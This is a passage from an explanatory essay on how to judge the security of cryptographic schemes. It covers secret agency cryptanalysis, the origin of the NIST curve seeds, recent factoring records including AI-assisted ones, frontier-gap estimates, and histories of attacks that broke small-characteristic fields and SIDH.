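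The clearest lead on unpublished work comes from DES. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking symmetric ciphers. It was less effective against DES than against many slightly altered versions of it. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, then revealed that the design team had known about the method and had designed DES to resist it. In a 1994 paper, he dated IBM's knowledge to 1974, about 16 years before Biham and Shamir's publication, and explained that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. DES's unusual resistance to the attack supports his account.

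Insiders' statements from the time were less reliable. Walter Tuchman, who led the product team at IBM, told an interviewer in 1978, "The NSA did not dictate a single wire!" The following year the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the charge of tampering "totally false". But according to passages Bernstein quotes from an internal NSA history, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against everything except brute force, while pressing for a shorter key. IBM's key was 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. The public learned this because the National Security Archive, a non-profit independent of the NSA, began requesting the history's declassification in 2006 and obtained parts of it in 2008 and 2013.

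The NSA therefore helped to make DES stronger in one way and weaker in another. The eight missing bits made a search of all the keys 256 times easier. Outsiders noticed this immediately, and Whitfield Diffie proposed a longer key at a government workshop in 1976. Outsiders didn't find the attack that the designers had defended against until 1990. It would have been partly wrong to infer from the NSA's involvement either that DES was sound or that it was unsound.

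GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed public-key cryptography in secret before it was publicly known. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, more than six years before Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found what is essentially RSA, about four years before its public inventors did. Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie–Hellman key exchange in 1974, about two years before it was published. GCHQ did not release their papers until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery.

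GCHQ invented these schemes first, but that doesn't show it was any better at breaking them. Still, anyone there who considered using Cocks's scheme had a good reason to study factoring, and a count of published attacks would miss any work they did on it.

Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA designed for telephone encryption, was a test of whether the public could rely on an agency's secret cryptanalysis. In 1993 the government invited five outside experts, including Tuchman, to examine the classified design. They had little time and relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own evaluation, though they also ran some tests themselves. Their interim report found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack through a shortcut attack. The NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, and within a year Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds.

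The panel's conclusion held, because the attack didn't extend to the full cipher, but a margin of one round looks uncomfortably small to outsiders. The NSA may have known the relevant technique and judged precisely how many rounds were needed, or it may have been lucky. We can't tell which from this episode, so we can't use it to measure how far ahead the agency was.

A more recent case came to light through malware. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, and it should be infeasible to make two files with the same fingerprint. Academics publicly broke MD5 in 2004, 12 years after it was published. In 2012 investigators announced that malware called Flame had been exploiting this weakness since at least 2010. According to an analysis that Bernstein quotes, Flame's creators had used an "entirely new and unknown" variant of the published attack, and designing it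 "required world-class cryptanalysis". The analysts thought it reasonable to assume that this work came before the public version. That would put Flame's creators ahead of academics in technique, but only against a function that academics had already broken, and nobody has established how long the lead was.

The public field has grown enormously since the 1970s, when almost nobody outside government and a few companies studied cryptography, so the gap may have closed. But outsiders can measure a lead only after it ends. If an agency found a way to attack lattices in 2015 and has said nothing, that lead can't appear in any list of historical cases, so the list is biased towards leads that ended.

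We can't estimate the amount of unpublished work from budgets either. NSA documents leaked in 2013 listed about $250 million a year for a project to make commercial products "exploitable", and one of its goals was to influence standards for public-key technology. Because this money was for influencing companies and standards bodies, we can't convert it into years of work on ECDLP.

An agency's choices for protecting its own government's secrets are somewhat more informative than its silence, because bad choices would hurt the agency itself. SMBlog recounts that the NSA urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later, the agency advised those who hadn't yet moved to save their money for quantum-resistant algorithms. The 2005 recommendation was modest evidence that the NSA knew of no practical attack on the curves it recommended. The later advice is harder to interpret,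 because the NSA gave the prospect of quantum computers as its reason and outsiders couldn't check whether it had others.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

A different suspicion was that the NSA had used secret knowledge to choose bad elliptic curves. NIST published standard curves in 2000, including P-256. A fixed procedure hashes a string of bytes called a seed and uses the result to set one of the curve's parameters, so anyone can check that a curve came from its seed. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

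Hashing the seed prevents someone from picking a particular curve and working backwards to a seed, but not from trying seed after seed. Bernstein cites Michael Scott's objection that if the NSA knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have kept trying seeds until it found a weak curve, which would have taken about a million attempts on average. People had some reason to think the agency capable of this. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised.

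*A Good Day for Cryptography* (Shannon Robinson, 2026) reports that two NSA engineers generated the seeds in the late 1990s and later couldn't remember how. The favourite story was that one of them, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using Claude, found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the engineers had started with the current time. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with his own version of the program. Starting the generator with a time in the early hours of 16 August 1997 (GMT) produces P-256's seed on the 1,842nd try. The story about the joke was wrong, which is a good reason to prefer documents and working code to recollections when studying secret work.

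The finding greatly reduces the number of choices the NSA could have had. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 usable curves that followed, which gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to steer the choice towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out their scenario.

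In Scott's original example, however, a billion choices would be enough to find a curve with a one-in-a-million weakness, if someone at the NSA had searched for a suitable timestamp. A timestamp chosen that way would look like any other. The case against this scenario comes mainly from Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness that then escaped more than 15 years of public cryptanalysis. Valsorda now puts it at 25 years. Koblitz and Menezes's argument depends on how hard public researchers had looked, which Green is trying to measure.

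The reconstructed program produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST and the earlier industry standard published, and one of the unpublished seeds comes just before P-256's. Valsorda and his colleagues tried several explanations, but none fitted well. He suggests that a bug may have rejected half the good curves, since checking a curve was state-of-the-art work in 1997. He allowed for 16 candidates, which covers this uncertainty, so the extra seeds don't make the scenario that needed 2⁷⁰ choices plausible.

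None of this is evidence about whether ECDLP is easier than people think for every curve of a given size. The NSA's December advice, which Schneier quotes, drops P-256 from the list of approved curves but keeps P-384, whose seed the same generator produced two weeks after P-256's.

### Hours reported by design teams

Designers sometimes report how long they spent trying to break their own work. Schneier and his colleagues wrote in their 1998 paper on Twofish that they had spent over a thousand hours trying to break the cipher, or about half a working year for one person. The figure usually given for DES is much larger. In a comment on the AES contest that Bernstein quotes, European cryptographers called the effort spent evaluating the five finalists "very limited" compared with "the 17 man-years spent by IBM on DES in the 1970s".

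At 2,000 hours a year, IBM's figure would be 34 times the one for Twofish. But the figure is second-hand, and it is unclear from the comment what work it covers. Tuchman described DES as the result of six years of research and development by his own group, IBM's mathematicians and university consultants. Seventeen person-years over six years averages fewer than three people, which seems low for three groups. The figure may therefore cover only the attempts to break the cipher, or some other part of the project.

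Estimates of hours made afterwards can be badly wrong. Bernstein imagines someone who publishes a faster program for a cipher two years after a contest begins. An observer might count this as 24 person-months of work and conclude that doing the same for 20 types of computer would take 480. But the programmer may have spent only two months on it, and each additional type might take only half a month. The total would then be under 12 person-months, about a fortieth of the first estimate. Cryptanalysis has the same problem, since people put an attack aside for months and return to it when they have an idea.

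Some reported hours are computer time rather than human work. During the AES contest, NIST declined to list some fast versions of the cipher Serpent because they had come from "1000 hours of execution of search programs". Bernstein points out that a few dozen processors could do that in a day. Someone who saw only "1,000 hours" beside both Serpent and Twofish might think Serpent's optimisers and Twofish's designers had made comparable efforts.

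Even if hours were recorded honestly and well, some would be more useful than others. A design team knows its cipher better than anyone else, so its first hundred hours may be more useful than a stranger's. But the team is likely to look for the attacks it had in mind while designing, and it has an interest in finding none. The designers of Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, said its table lookups were not vulnerable to attacks that measure how long encryption takes. NIST agreed, and both were wrong. More hours of the same analysis might not have helped, because the designers and NIST had misjudged how real computers behave.

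Counting reported hours and counting published papers can also produce completely different estimates of the effort behind the same work. Green's method would have counted almost none of the IBM team's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis if it had been applied to DES in 1980, because the team had published nothing about it.

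## Records set by actual computations

Green's study has a second yardstick, which depends on neither publication lists nor anyone's memory of hours worked. It compares the machine work needed to attack a scheme in use with the largest related computation that anyone has finished in public. In *How hard have we looked?*, the frontier gap *g* is

*g* = log₂ *W*(target) − log₂ *W*(largest public solve)

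The target is the best known attack on one scheme at one key size, such as P-256. The largest public solve is the largest related problem that somebody has solved and announced. *W* is the number of basic steps each takes under a cost model, and the logarithm converts that number to bits. If an attack takes 2⁸⁰ steps and the record took 2⁷⁰, the gap is 10 bits and the attack takes 1,024 times as much work. A gap of 35 bits means about 34 billion times as much work.

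Using the same model to estimate the work at both problem sizes cancels errors that are equal at both. If the model overestimates the work in every step by a factor of eight, both estimates rise by three bits and the difference between them stays the same. Memory use and data transfer between machines often grow with the problem, so errors in accounting for them don't cancel.

The gap for P-256 is 69 bits, so an attack would take about 590 billion billion times the work of the record. The gap for RSA-2048 is roughly 35 bits. The lattice figure covers only a single run of the attack's core computation, called a sieve. In Green's model, a full attack on ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, adds about nine bits, which makes it about 500 times as much work as the lattice figure.

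### Factoring

The company behind RSA published a list of numbers in the 1990s as a challenge, and people have been factoring them ever since. Some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-260 has 260 digits, but RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits.

LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* credits the same six people with factoring RSA-240 in December 2019 and RSA-250 in February 2020. The RSA-250 computation used tens of thousands of machines for a few months, according to the announcement reproduced by Schneier (2020) in *RSA-250 Factored*. That record stood for six and a half years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Cook (2026) reported the result that day in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with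 Claude. Weis (2026) gives the two primes in *RSA-896*, with almost no other information.

The primes are almost all the proof the result needs, since anyone can multiply them. Lu's first announcement was a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* described the confusion about how he had found the number, but checking the division didn't require knowing that. The costs are harder to check, because they come from the people who ran the computations.

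| Number | Bits | Factored | Reported cost | Modelled gap to RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | 900 core-years | 39 bits |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 38 bits |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | 36 bits |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | 35 bits |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is the same for a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Most of the costs come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records. The gaps come from the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best general factoring method. Its leading term puts the work of factoring a number *N* at

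exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

This gives about 2^81.9 for RSA-896 and 2^116.9 for RSA-2048, and the difference is Green's 35 bits. The formula predicts that RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, and the same team, working within a few months, needed 3.0 times as many core-years. This is an easy test, though, because RSA-240 and RSA-250 are less than two bits apart, while going from RSA-896 to RSA-2048 means extrapolating across 35.

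Extrapolating from 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 gives about a trillion GPU-years for RSA-2048, or a million years on a million GPUs. RSA-1024, an older size that some systems still use, needs only about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. Weis's peak of 2,048 GPUs could do that in just over five months if the computation scaled up perfectly.

Lu and Weis set the September records by running the existing method on GPUs. By the formula, RSA-896 should take 6.7 times the work of RSA-250, or about 18,000 core-years on the processors used in 2020. Weis needed about 30 GPU-years, which suggests that each GPU replaced roughly 600 cores. This greatly reduced the processor time needed, but it narrowed the gap by less than three bits because *W* counts steps, not how long they take.

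Lu then factored RSA-270 in November. It also has 270 digits but is one bit shorter than RSA-896, so Weis still holds the record for length.

### Elliptic curves

Green's figures also imply a rough size for the elliptic-curve record. The general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256, and subtracting the 69-bit gap leaves 2⁵⁹ steps for the record. *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, from the daily challenge site ECDLP LIVE, lists 2⁵⁶ steps for a 112-bit curve, so the record should be for a curve a few bits longer.

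In December 2016, Bernstein, Lange and five colleagues announced that they had solved a discrete logarithm among about 2^117.35 possibilities, after roughly six months on up to 576 reprogrammable chips. The general attack takes about the square root of the number of possibilities, so breaking P-256 this way would take about 2^69.3 times as much work, where 69.3 is half the difference between 256 and 117.35.

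If Green used that record, it was nearly ten years old at his 9 October data cutoff, while the factoring record was less than three weeks old. The elliptic-curve gap therefore compares P-256 with what a small academic team could do in 2016, while the RSA gap compares RSA-2048 with what someone at a leading AI company could do in 2026.

### Equal gaps and unequal safety

The gap for P-256 is 34 bits wider than the gap for RSA-2048, but by the usual estimates P-256 is only 16 bits stronger (128 bits against 112). The difference between the records accounts for almost all of the other 18 bits. *Is RSA broken?* rates the factoring record, RSA-896, at about 76 bits on the scale that gives RSA-2048 its 112, which is 17 bits above the elliptic-curve record of 59.

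Part of that 17-bit lead comes from differences in what counts as a step. If Weis's computation took 2⁷⁶ steps in 30 GPU-years, each GPU must have performed about 80 trillion steps a second, so a step can be little more than a single arithmetic operation. A step in the elliptic-curve attack adds two points, which takes hundreds of such operations. The rest of the lead probably reflects how much computing people chose to do. If someone ran an elliptic-curve computation 16 times the size of the record, P-256's gap would fall to 65 bits, but P-256 would be no weaker. Similarly, a scheme can keep a wide gap because nobody bothers to attack it on a large scale.

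Attacks also differ in how much memory they need. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* argues against counting only what processors do, because memory chips and communications equipment are also made of memory elements, logic gates and wires. All of these parts do something on every tick of the clock, and an attacker has to pay for all of them. Counting them all barely changes the estimate for the general attack on elliptic curves, which needs almost no memory. A lattice sieve needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so an attack on ML-KEM-512 would cost more than a count of its steps suggests. Estimates of how much more have differed by tens of bits.

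Factoring is somewhere between the two. Of RSA-250's 2,700 core-years, 2,450 went into a stage that can be split among thousands of separate machines. The other 250 went into a stage where the machines have to keep exchanging data, which gets harder as the numbers grow. The leading term of the formula leaves this out, so RSA-2048 may be more than 35 bits away. Green's model is even coarser for HQC, the code-based backup to ML-KEM.

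The largest possible error is in the choice of attack. *W*(target) is the work of the best publicly known attack, and a better one narrows the gap before anyone has computed anything. If the weakness that Schneier's source reported in P-256 turned out to remove a hypothetical 20 bits, the gap would be 49 bits. It would also have been 49 bits in October, because a weakness in the mathematics exists before anyone finds it. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point about the weaknesses they announced in December.

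CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by the panel of cryptographers that reviewed the "galactic" quantum attack, reports that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Green's gap for lattices is based on a model of an attack by ordinary computers, so it didn't change.

Cryptographers have long wanted one measure of key strength for every family of algorithms, but Smart and Thomé observe in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* that different algorithms have different metrics. In *Universal security*, Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé proposed a common metric, the amount of water that the energy needed for an attack could boil. A key might then have the security of a swimming pool or a lake. Energy has an advantage over step counts because it covers memory and wiring as well as processors.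 But cryptographers still have to estimate the energy for a computation that nobody has run, so the extrapolation is as uncertain as before.

### Estimates from 1996 and 2012

Schneier was estimating the cost of attacks long before he linked to Green's site. In January 1996, Blaze, Schneier and five others recommended that symmetric keys be at least 75 bits long for protection at the time and at least 90 bits for the next 20 years. US export rules then generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys.

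They estimated that a $200 reprogrammable chip could test 30 million DES keys a second, and a $10 custom chip 200 million. A company that spent $300,000 on reprogrammable chips would find a 56-bit DES key in 19 days on average, or in three hours with custom chips. An intelligence agency with $300 million could do it in 12 seconds. With the cost of the custom chips spread over their three-year life, each key would cost $38.

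They then scaled these figures up to a 75-bit key, which is 19 bits longer than a DES key and so takes about 524,000 times as much work to find. The agency's time per key rises from 12 seconds to about 70 days, and its cost per key from $38 to about $19 million. The authors remarked that at five keys a year, the victims would have to be "fat targets indeed". To allow for the next 20 years, they used Moore's Law, by which computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. That gives 13.3 doublings, which they rounded up to 14 bits. Adding these to 75 gives 89 bits, one fewer than the 90 they recommended.

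All of this assumed that the attacker had no shortcut and must try the keys one by one. They warned that cryptographers would consider this "a rash assumption" and that many would recommend keys two or more times as long. Public-key systems do have shortcuts, so they wrote that these needed keys at least ten times as long. At that minimum, a 90-bit level of protection would call for about 900 bits of RSA. As far as anyone has publicly shown, this minimum lasted the 20 years they wanted. Weis factored an 896-bit number 30 years after they wrote.

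A frontier gap can close quickly. According to the same report, two French graduate students had recently found a 40-bit Netscape key in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers. The gap between that computation and breaking DES was 16 bits, or about 65,000 times the work. At one bit every 18 months, it would have taken 24 years to close. Volunteers searching over the internet first recovered a DES key in June 1997, about 17 months after the report.

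The record rose by a factor of 65,000 in 17 months because the students had spent nothing on theirs, while the people who searched for the DES key recruited thousands of machines for months. Computers had not sped up by nearly that much. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis also used idle machines, in his case GPUs, so a determined attacker could go well beyond his record. Even after another 16 bits of effort, factoring RSA-2048 would take about 19 bits more, or half a million times the work.

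Records can also lag behind hardware for years. A team factored RSA-768 in December 2009, and by the same formula RSA-896 took about 5.3 bits more work. Moore's Law would have predicted about 11 bits of growth between the two factorizations. Public factoring therefore fell behind what the same money could have bought, perhaps because few people were willing to pay for it.

In *Using the Cloud to Determine Key Strengths*, Kleinjung, Lenstra and colleagues (2012) tried to estimate the cost of attacks without setting records or designing chips. They distrusted paper designs for chips because, in their experience, these were always harder to get working than expected. They also argued that a record computation that uses no new ideas may have little scientific value, because running part of it is often enough to estimate the cost of the whole. So they rented computers from Amazon, ran a small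 but representative part of each attack, and calculated the full cost from that. A cloud company's prices have to cover machines, electricity, cooling and repairs, which researchers often leave out of their estimates.

Their prices depended heavily on how long the attacker could wait. They measured work in units of roughly one 2007 processor running for a year. Each unit cost about $115 if the job could take three years, $170 if it had to finish in one, and $290 if the attacker wanted it as fast as possible. A job of 10,000 units could cost $1.15 million or $2.9 million, depending on the deadline. The three-year price had been $150 the year before, so the same attack had become 23% cheaper, a change of less than 0.4 bits, without any progress in cryptanalysis.

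They did see a case for finishing some computations, writing that for certain algorithms only the full computation prepares people for the problems that appear at larger sizes. The data-exchange stage in factoring is a likely example, since it is hard to predict from a small sample how thousands of machines will handle the full exchange.

### A forgery that waited 19 years

A list of records includes only attacks that someone has carried out. In September 2026, researchers announced that they had forged RSA signatures made with 1,024-bit keys, without factoring anything. Schneier (2026), in *New Attack Against RSA*, put "new" in quotation marks because the implementation was new but the original research was from 2007.

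The computation took 1,380 core-years, about half of what RSA-250 took in 2020. It ran for more than five months, so it used at most about 3,300 cores on average. Processor cores differ, so the comparison with RSA-250 is rough, but a lack of computing power can't explain the last six years of the delay. The demonstration also needed good software and someone who thought it was worth the trouble. Forging signatures on 1,024-bit keys may not have seemed exciting when standards bodies were already telling people to stop using them.

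The attack doesn't reveal the private key, and it works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that normal RSA signatures include. The forger also needs the signer to answer an enormous number of requests. Antipov (2026), a Russian report on a later version, gives the number as four billion for one forgery in its headline, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the work also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

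Nobody would have predicted this forgery from the factoring records. No one has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA challenge number, and by the formula it would take about 200 times the work of RSA-250. At 2020 efficiency that is about 540,000 core-years, nearly 400 times the computation used for the forgery. A frontier gap for factoring measures how hard it is to recover the key, but for this one kind of signature an attacker could use a method that took less work and had been public since 2007.

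The next improvement came soon after a public implementation became available. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by 9 November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed for the forgery and had also found a way to factor 1,024-bit keys with less computation. Antipov puts the reduction at a factor of 3.5, which would bring 1,380 core-years down to about 390. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure.

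## How known attacks have improved and which schemes fell

A frontier gap assumes a particular attack, so anyone who relies on one is betting that nobody will find a much better attack. The usual defence of that bet is that if capable people have worked on a problem for decades and the best attack has hardly improved, they have probably found most of what there is to find. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013), Bernstein and Lange write that cryptanalysis of AES-128, P-256 and RSA-3072 has apparently "stabilized sufficiently" to support the common belief that each takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break.

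A history of attacks shows what researchers found, which a count of papers leaves out. Most people would rather rely on a problem whose attacks haven't improved since 1990 than on one whose attacks get faster every year, even if both have had the same number of research-allocation years.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of how likely an attack is to improve after years without progress. If *n* years have passed without an improvement and we know nothing else, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Cryptographers proposed elliptic curves in 1985, and at the end of 2025, 40 years later, the general attack still took about as many steps as the square root of the number of keys. Under the rule, the chance of a better attack within ten years would be about 20%. For a problem with only ten years without an improvement, it would be 48%.

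The rule is too pessimistic if no better attack exists, because it assumes that one will eventually be found. It also treats all years alike, although 200 researchers get more done in a year than five do. Counting research-allocation years instead of calendar years would help, but a problem that receives as much new work as it has received in total so far would then have about a one-half chance of an improvement, however long it has gone without one.

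### The leading-term index

*How hard have we looked?* traces selected attacks over time with a *leading-term index*. The formula for an attack's running time usually has one part that grows very fast and others that grow slowly. The index keeps only the fast-growing part and expresses it in bits. Suppose an attack on a problem of size *n* takes 100 × *n*² × 2^(0.3*n*) steps. At *n* = 400 the index is 120, but the full formula gives about 144 bits. If an improvement made the 100 × *n*² part 1,000 times smaller, the attack would run 1,000 times faster, but the index would still be 120.

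The study plots the index at a fixed problem size, where the line falls when an attack improves. It also plots the problem size needed to keep the index at 128, where the line rises instead. Neither plot measures security bits. For RSA-2048, for example, the leading term gives 117 bits, while the usual estimate is 112.

The table below gives rough figures for an index of this kind, calculated from well-known published formulas.

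| Problem | Large gains in the leading term | Roughly flat since |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | About 30 bits for RSA-2048, when the number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve | Early 1990s |
| ECDLP on well-chosen curves | None at the sizes in use | 1985 |
| Lattices, dimension 406 | About 50 bits between 2008 and 2016 | 2016 |
| Decoding with many errors | About a fifth of the exponent between 1962 and 2015 | 2015 |
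| Decoding as the McEliece scheme uses it | None | 1978 |

On this evidence, lattices have the shortest record of stability among the main families, although Green counts more research on them than on elliptic curves. The study uses dimension 406, which represents one call to the core step of an attack, as in the frontier gap.

Attacks on lattices also got faster in practice after 2016. In 2019 a team solved a public lattice challenge in dimension 151 about 400 times faster than was reported for the previous record, in dimension 150. That is a gain of nearly nine bits, though the leading exponent for sieving didn't change. Green's study calls an unchanged exponent "a narrow kind of stability" and lists better reduction methods, memory trade-offs and better implementations among the improvements that an index of this kind misses.

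The two rows for decoding show how much the result depends on which version of the problem the analyst picks. The study follows a version with many errors, where the exponent has fallen. The McEliece scheme, from 1978, uses relatively few errors. Its best attacks have improved a little at practical sizes, but Bernstein and Chou, in *CryptAttackTester*, report "zero change" in the asymptotic exponents since then. HQC, the back-up to ML-KEM, also uses few errors, so the study's falling exponent makes HQC look less stable than it has been.

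The record for elliptic curves is flat partly because cryptographers stop counting the curves that fail. Researchers found fast attacks on several special classes of curve in the 1990s, and standards now exclude those curves. Diem's *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves* (2010) proved that the problem can be solved in less than exponential time for curves over certain extension fields, which are number systems built up from smaller ones. P-256 uses a prime field, so Diem's result doesn't apply to it. "Flat since 1985" therefore describes the curves that survived, and someone choosing a curve in 1985 couldn't have known which would.

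An index can also fall without any practical effect. The work required for the "galactic" quantum attack on structured lattices grows far more slowly with key length than in earlier attacks, but Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

### Twenty-nine flat years, then 2013

Attacks on discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic went through one of the longest periods without much improvement. These fields are number systems built from a small prime such as 2 or 3, and an element can be as simple as a string of binary digits. Arithmetic in them is fast, and from about 2000 designers used them for pairing-based cryptography, which allows unusual features such as using an email address as a public key.

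Cryptographers describe attacks on this problem with a number α between 0 and 1. The running time is roughly

exp(*c* × (ln *N*)^α × (ln ln *N*)^(1−α))

where *N* is the size of the field and *c* is a constant. At α = 1 the attack is exponential, so a key eight times as long takes eight times as many bits of work. At α = 1/3 the same change only a little more than doubles the bits. At α = 0 the attack is polynomial, and longer keys give hardly any protection.

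Coppersmith, an IBM cryptographer, reduced α to 1/3 for these fields in 1984. The timeline in *Discrete Logarithms* (2019) lists the next improvement in 2013, when Antoine Joux reduced it to 1/4. That same year, Joux and three colleagues found a *quasi-polynomial* attack, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time. Their analysis relied on unproved assumptions, but Kleinjung and Wesolowski proved in *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic* (2019) that such an attack exists.

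Researchers needed about another year to learn what this meant for actual keys. Designers had believed that one pairing system, which relied on a 4,892-bit field, provided 128 bits of security. A first analysis in 2013 concluded that the new methods did not affect its security. In 2014 Robert Granger, Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel estimated its security at about 59 bits. They also completely broke a second "128-bit" system, which the 2013 analysis had estimated at about 95 bits of security.

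By 2019 a team could compute discrete logarithms in a 30,750-bit field with about 2,900 core-years of computing. Another team had spent about 3,100 core-years on one in a prime field of only 795 bits. The faster attacks did not weaken prime fields, which the original Diffie–Hellman exchange uses, or ordinary elliptic curves like P-256. Pairing-based cryptography remained usable by moving to other fields, though a 2016 improvement reduced the security of the most popular replacement by at least 20 bits.

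*Technical history of discrete logarithms in small characteristic finite fields* (2016) notes that discrete logarithms had attracted considerable attention for 40 years. Just before 2013, Laplace's rule would have given about a 3% chance of an improvement in the following year. The improvement that came was unlikely but not shocking, and it ended the use of small characteristic fields for cryptography.

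The episode is also a reason not to relax completely about galactic attacks, because a careful first assessment of "no impact" in 2013 lasted about a year. CIRG expects someone to improve the quantum attack on structured lattices soon and says the key question is whether that will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

### SIDH

SIDH was a post-quantum key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. To break it, an attacker had to find a secret isogeny, which is a kind of map between two elliptic curves. The scheme attracted interest because its keys were small. NIST's contest included a version called SIKE, and on 5 July 2022 the agency moved it into a fourth round for further study.

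On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key from the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's designers had meant that version to be as hard to break as AES-128. An hour on one core is about 2⁴³ clock cycles, so the attack removed very roughly 85 bits of security. Larger keys couldn't restore the scheme's security, because other researchers soon showed that the attack runs in polynomial time.

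SIDH had been studied for 11 years, and the best attack on the full scheme had stayed much the same throughout. Confidence had even grown. In 2019 the SIKE team made the keys smaller after new analyses that accounted for memory concluded that the known attack was harder to run than people had assumed. Those analyses may well have been right about that attack.

There had been warnings of another kind. Researchers showed in 2016 that reusing SIDH keys was unsafe. From 2017 they published attacks on modified versions of the scheme, and they extended those attacks over the next few years. All of them exploited extra information that SIDH made public, as did the attack that broke it. That last attack also relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH existed. More hours from the same cryptographers might not have helped if none of them knew the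 theorem.

Other isogeny schemes survived, including the key exchange CSIDH and the signature scheme SQIsign, because they don't publish the extra information. Newer versions of SQIsign use the mathematics of the attack to run faster. Similarly, the lattice scheme ML-KEM survived the AI-found attack Green wrote about in July, which was on the lattice signature scheme HAWK.

### Would a count have helped?

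Counting cryptanalysis effort would probably have made people more confident in the security of small-characteristic fields. Green's study puts all finite-field discrete logarithms in one category, which is among the most heavily studied it covers. The same calculation in 2012 would have counted decades of work on prime fields toward the small-characteristic version, though much of that work had little bearing on the structure that Joux exploited.

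A count of cryptanalysis effort would have done better with SIDH. The scheme was young and few people worked on it, so its total would have been well below those for factoring or elliptic curves. But CSIDH and SQIsign were younger still and would have looked worse, and the 2022 attack didn't apply to them. A low total would have been a good reason to avoid relying on any isogeny scheme alone, but it couldn't have identified which one was about to be broken.

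The partial attacks on SIDH are a more serious difficulty, because a paper with a partial attack adds as much to the total as a paper with no attack. Each of these papers would have raised the total and made SIDH appear better tested, even though its results were grounds for doubt.

Both these cases are famous because the schemes fell, so we can't use them to estimate how often stable problems fall. A fairer test is to pick a past date, list everything that looked stable then, and see what happened. In 2005, at least five problems had gone ten years or more without a change in the leading terms of the best known attacks' running times. They were factoring, elliptic curves over prime fields, decoding as McEliece uses it, discrete logarithms in prime fields, and discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields. By the end of 2025, only the last had fallen.

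One out of five is weak evidence. If these were independent draws, the underlying rate could be anything from about 1% to 72%, and they aren't independent, since factoring and prime-field discrete logarithms can be attacked with much the same methods. Still, young schemes have done much worse. By Bernstein's count, researchers had broken about half of the 69 submissions that entered NIST's contest in 2017 by 2023. Long survival does seem to be some evidence of security, although that count used a looser definition of "broken" than the collapse of a whole problem.

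### Wrong estimates in published papers

The dates in Green's chart follow analyses that include later corrections, so the chart doesn't show what researchers believed in a given year, which was sometimes wrong. In June 2024 Bernstein and Chou listed five examples of such mistakes, four of them from peer-reviewed papers in prominent venues.

The oldest case concerns a 1984 factoring algorithm. In 1992 one of its two inventors and another mathematician withdrew the conjecture about its expected running time. In 2010 two cryptographers estimated that an attack on the subset-sum problem with *n* numbers took 2^(0.3113*n*) steps. The correct exponent, published the following year, was 0.337*n*, which adds about ten bits to the attack's difficulty when *n* is 400. A 2019 preprint reported an exponent of 0.255*n* for the same problem, but its authors withdrew it after three months.

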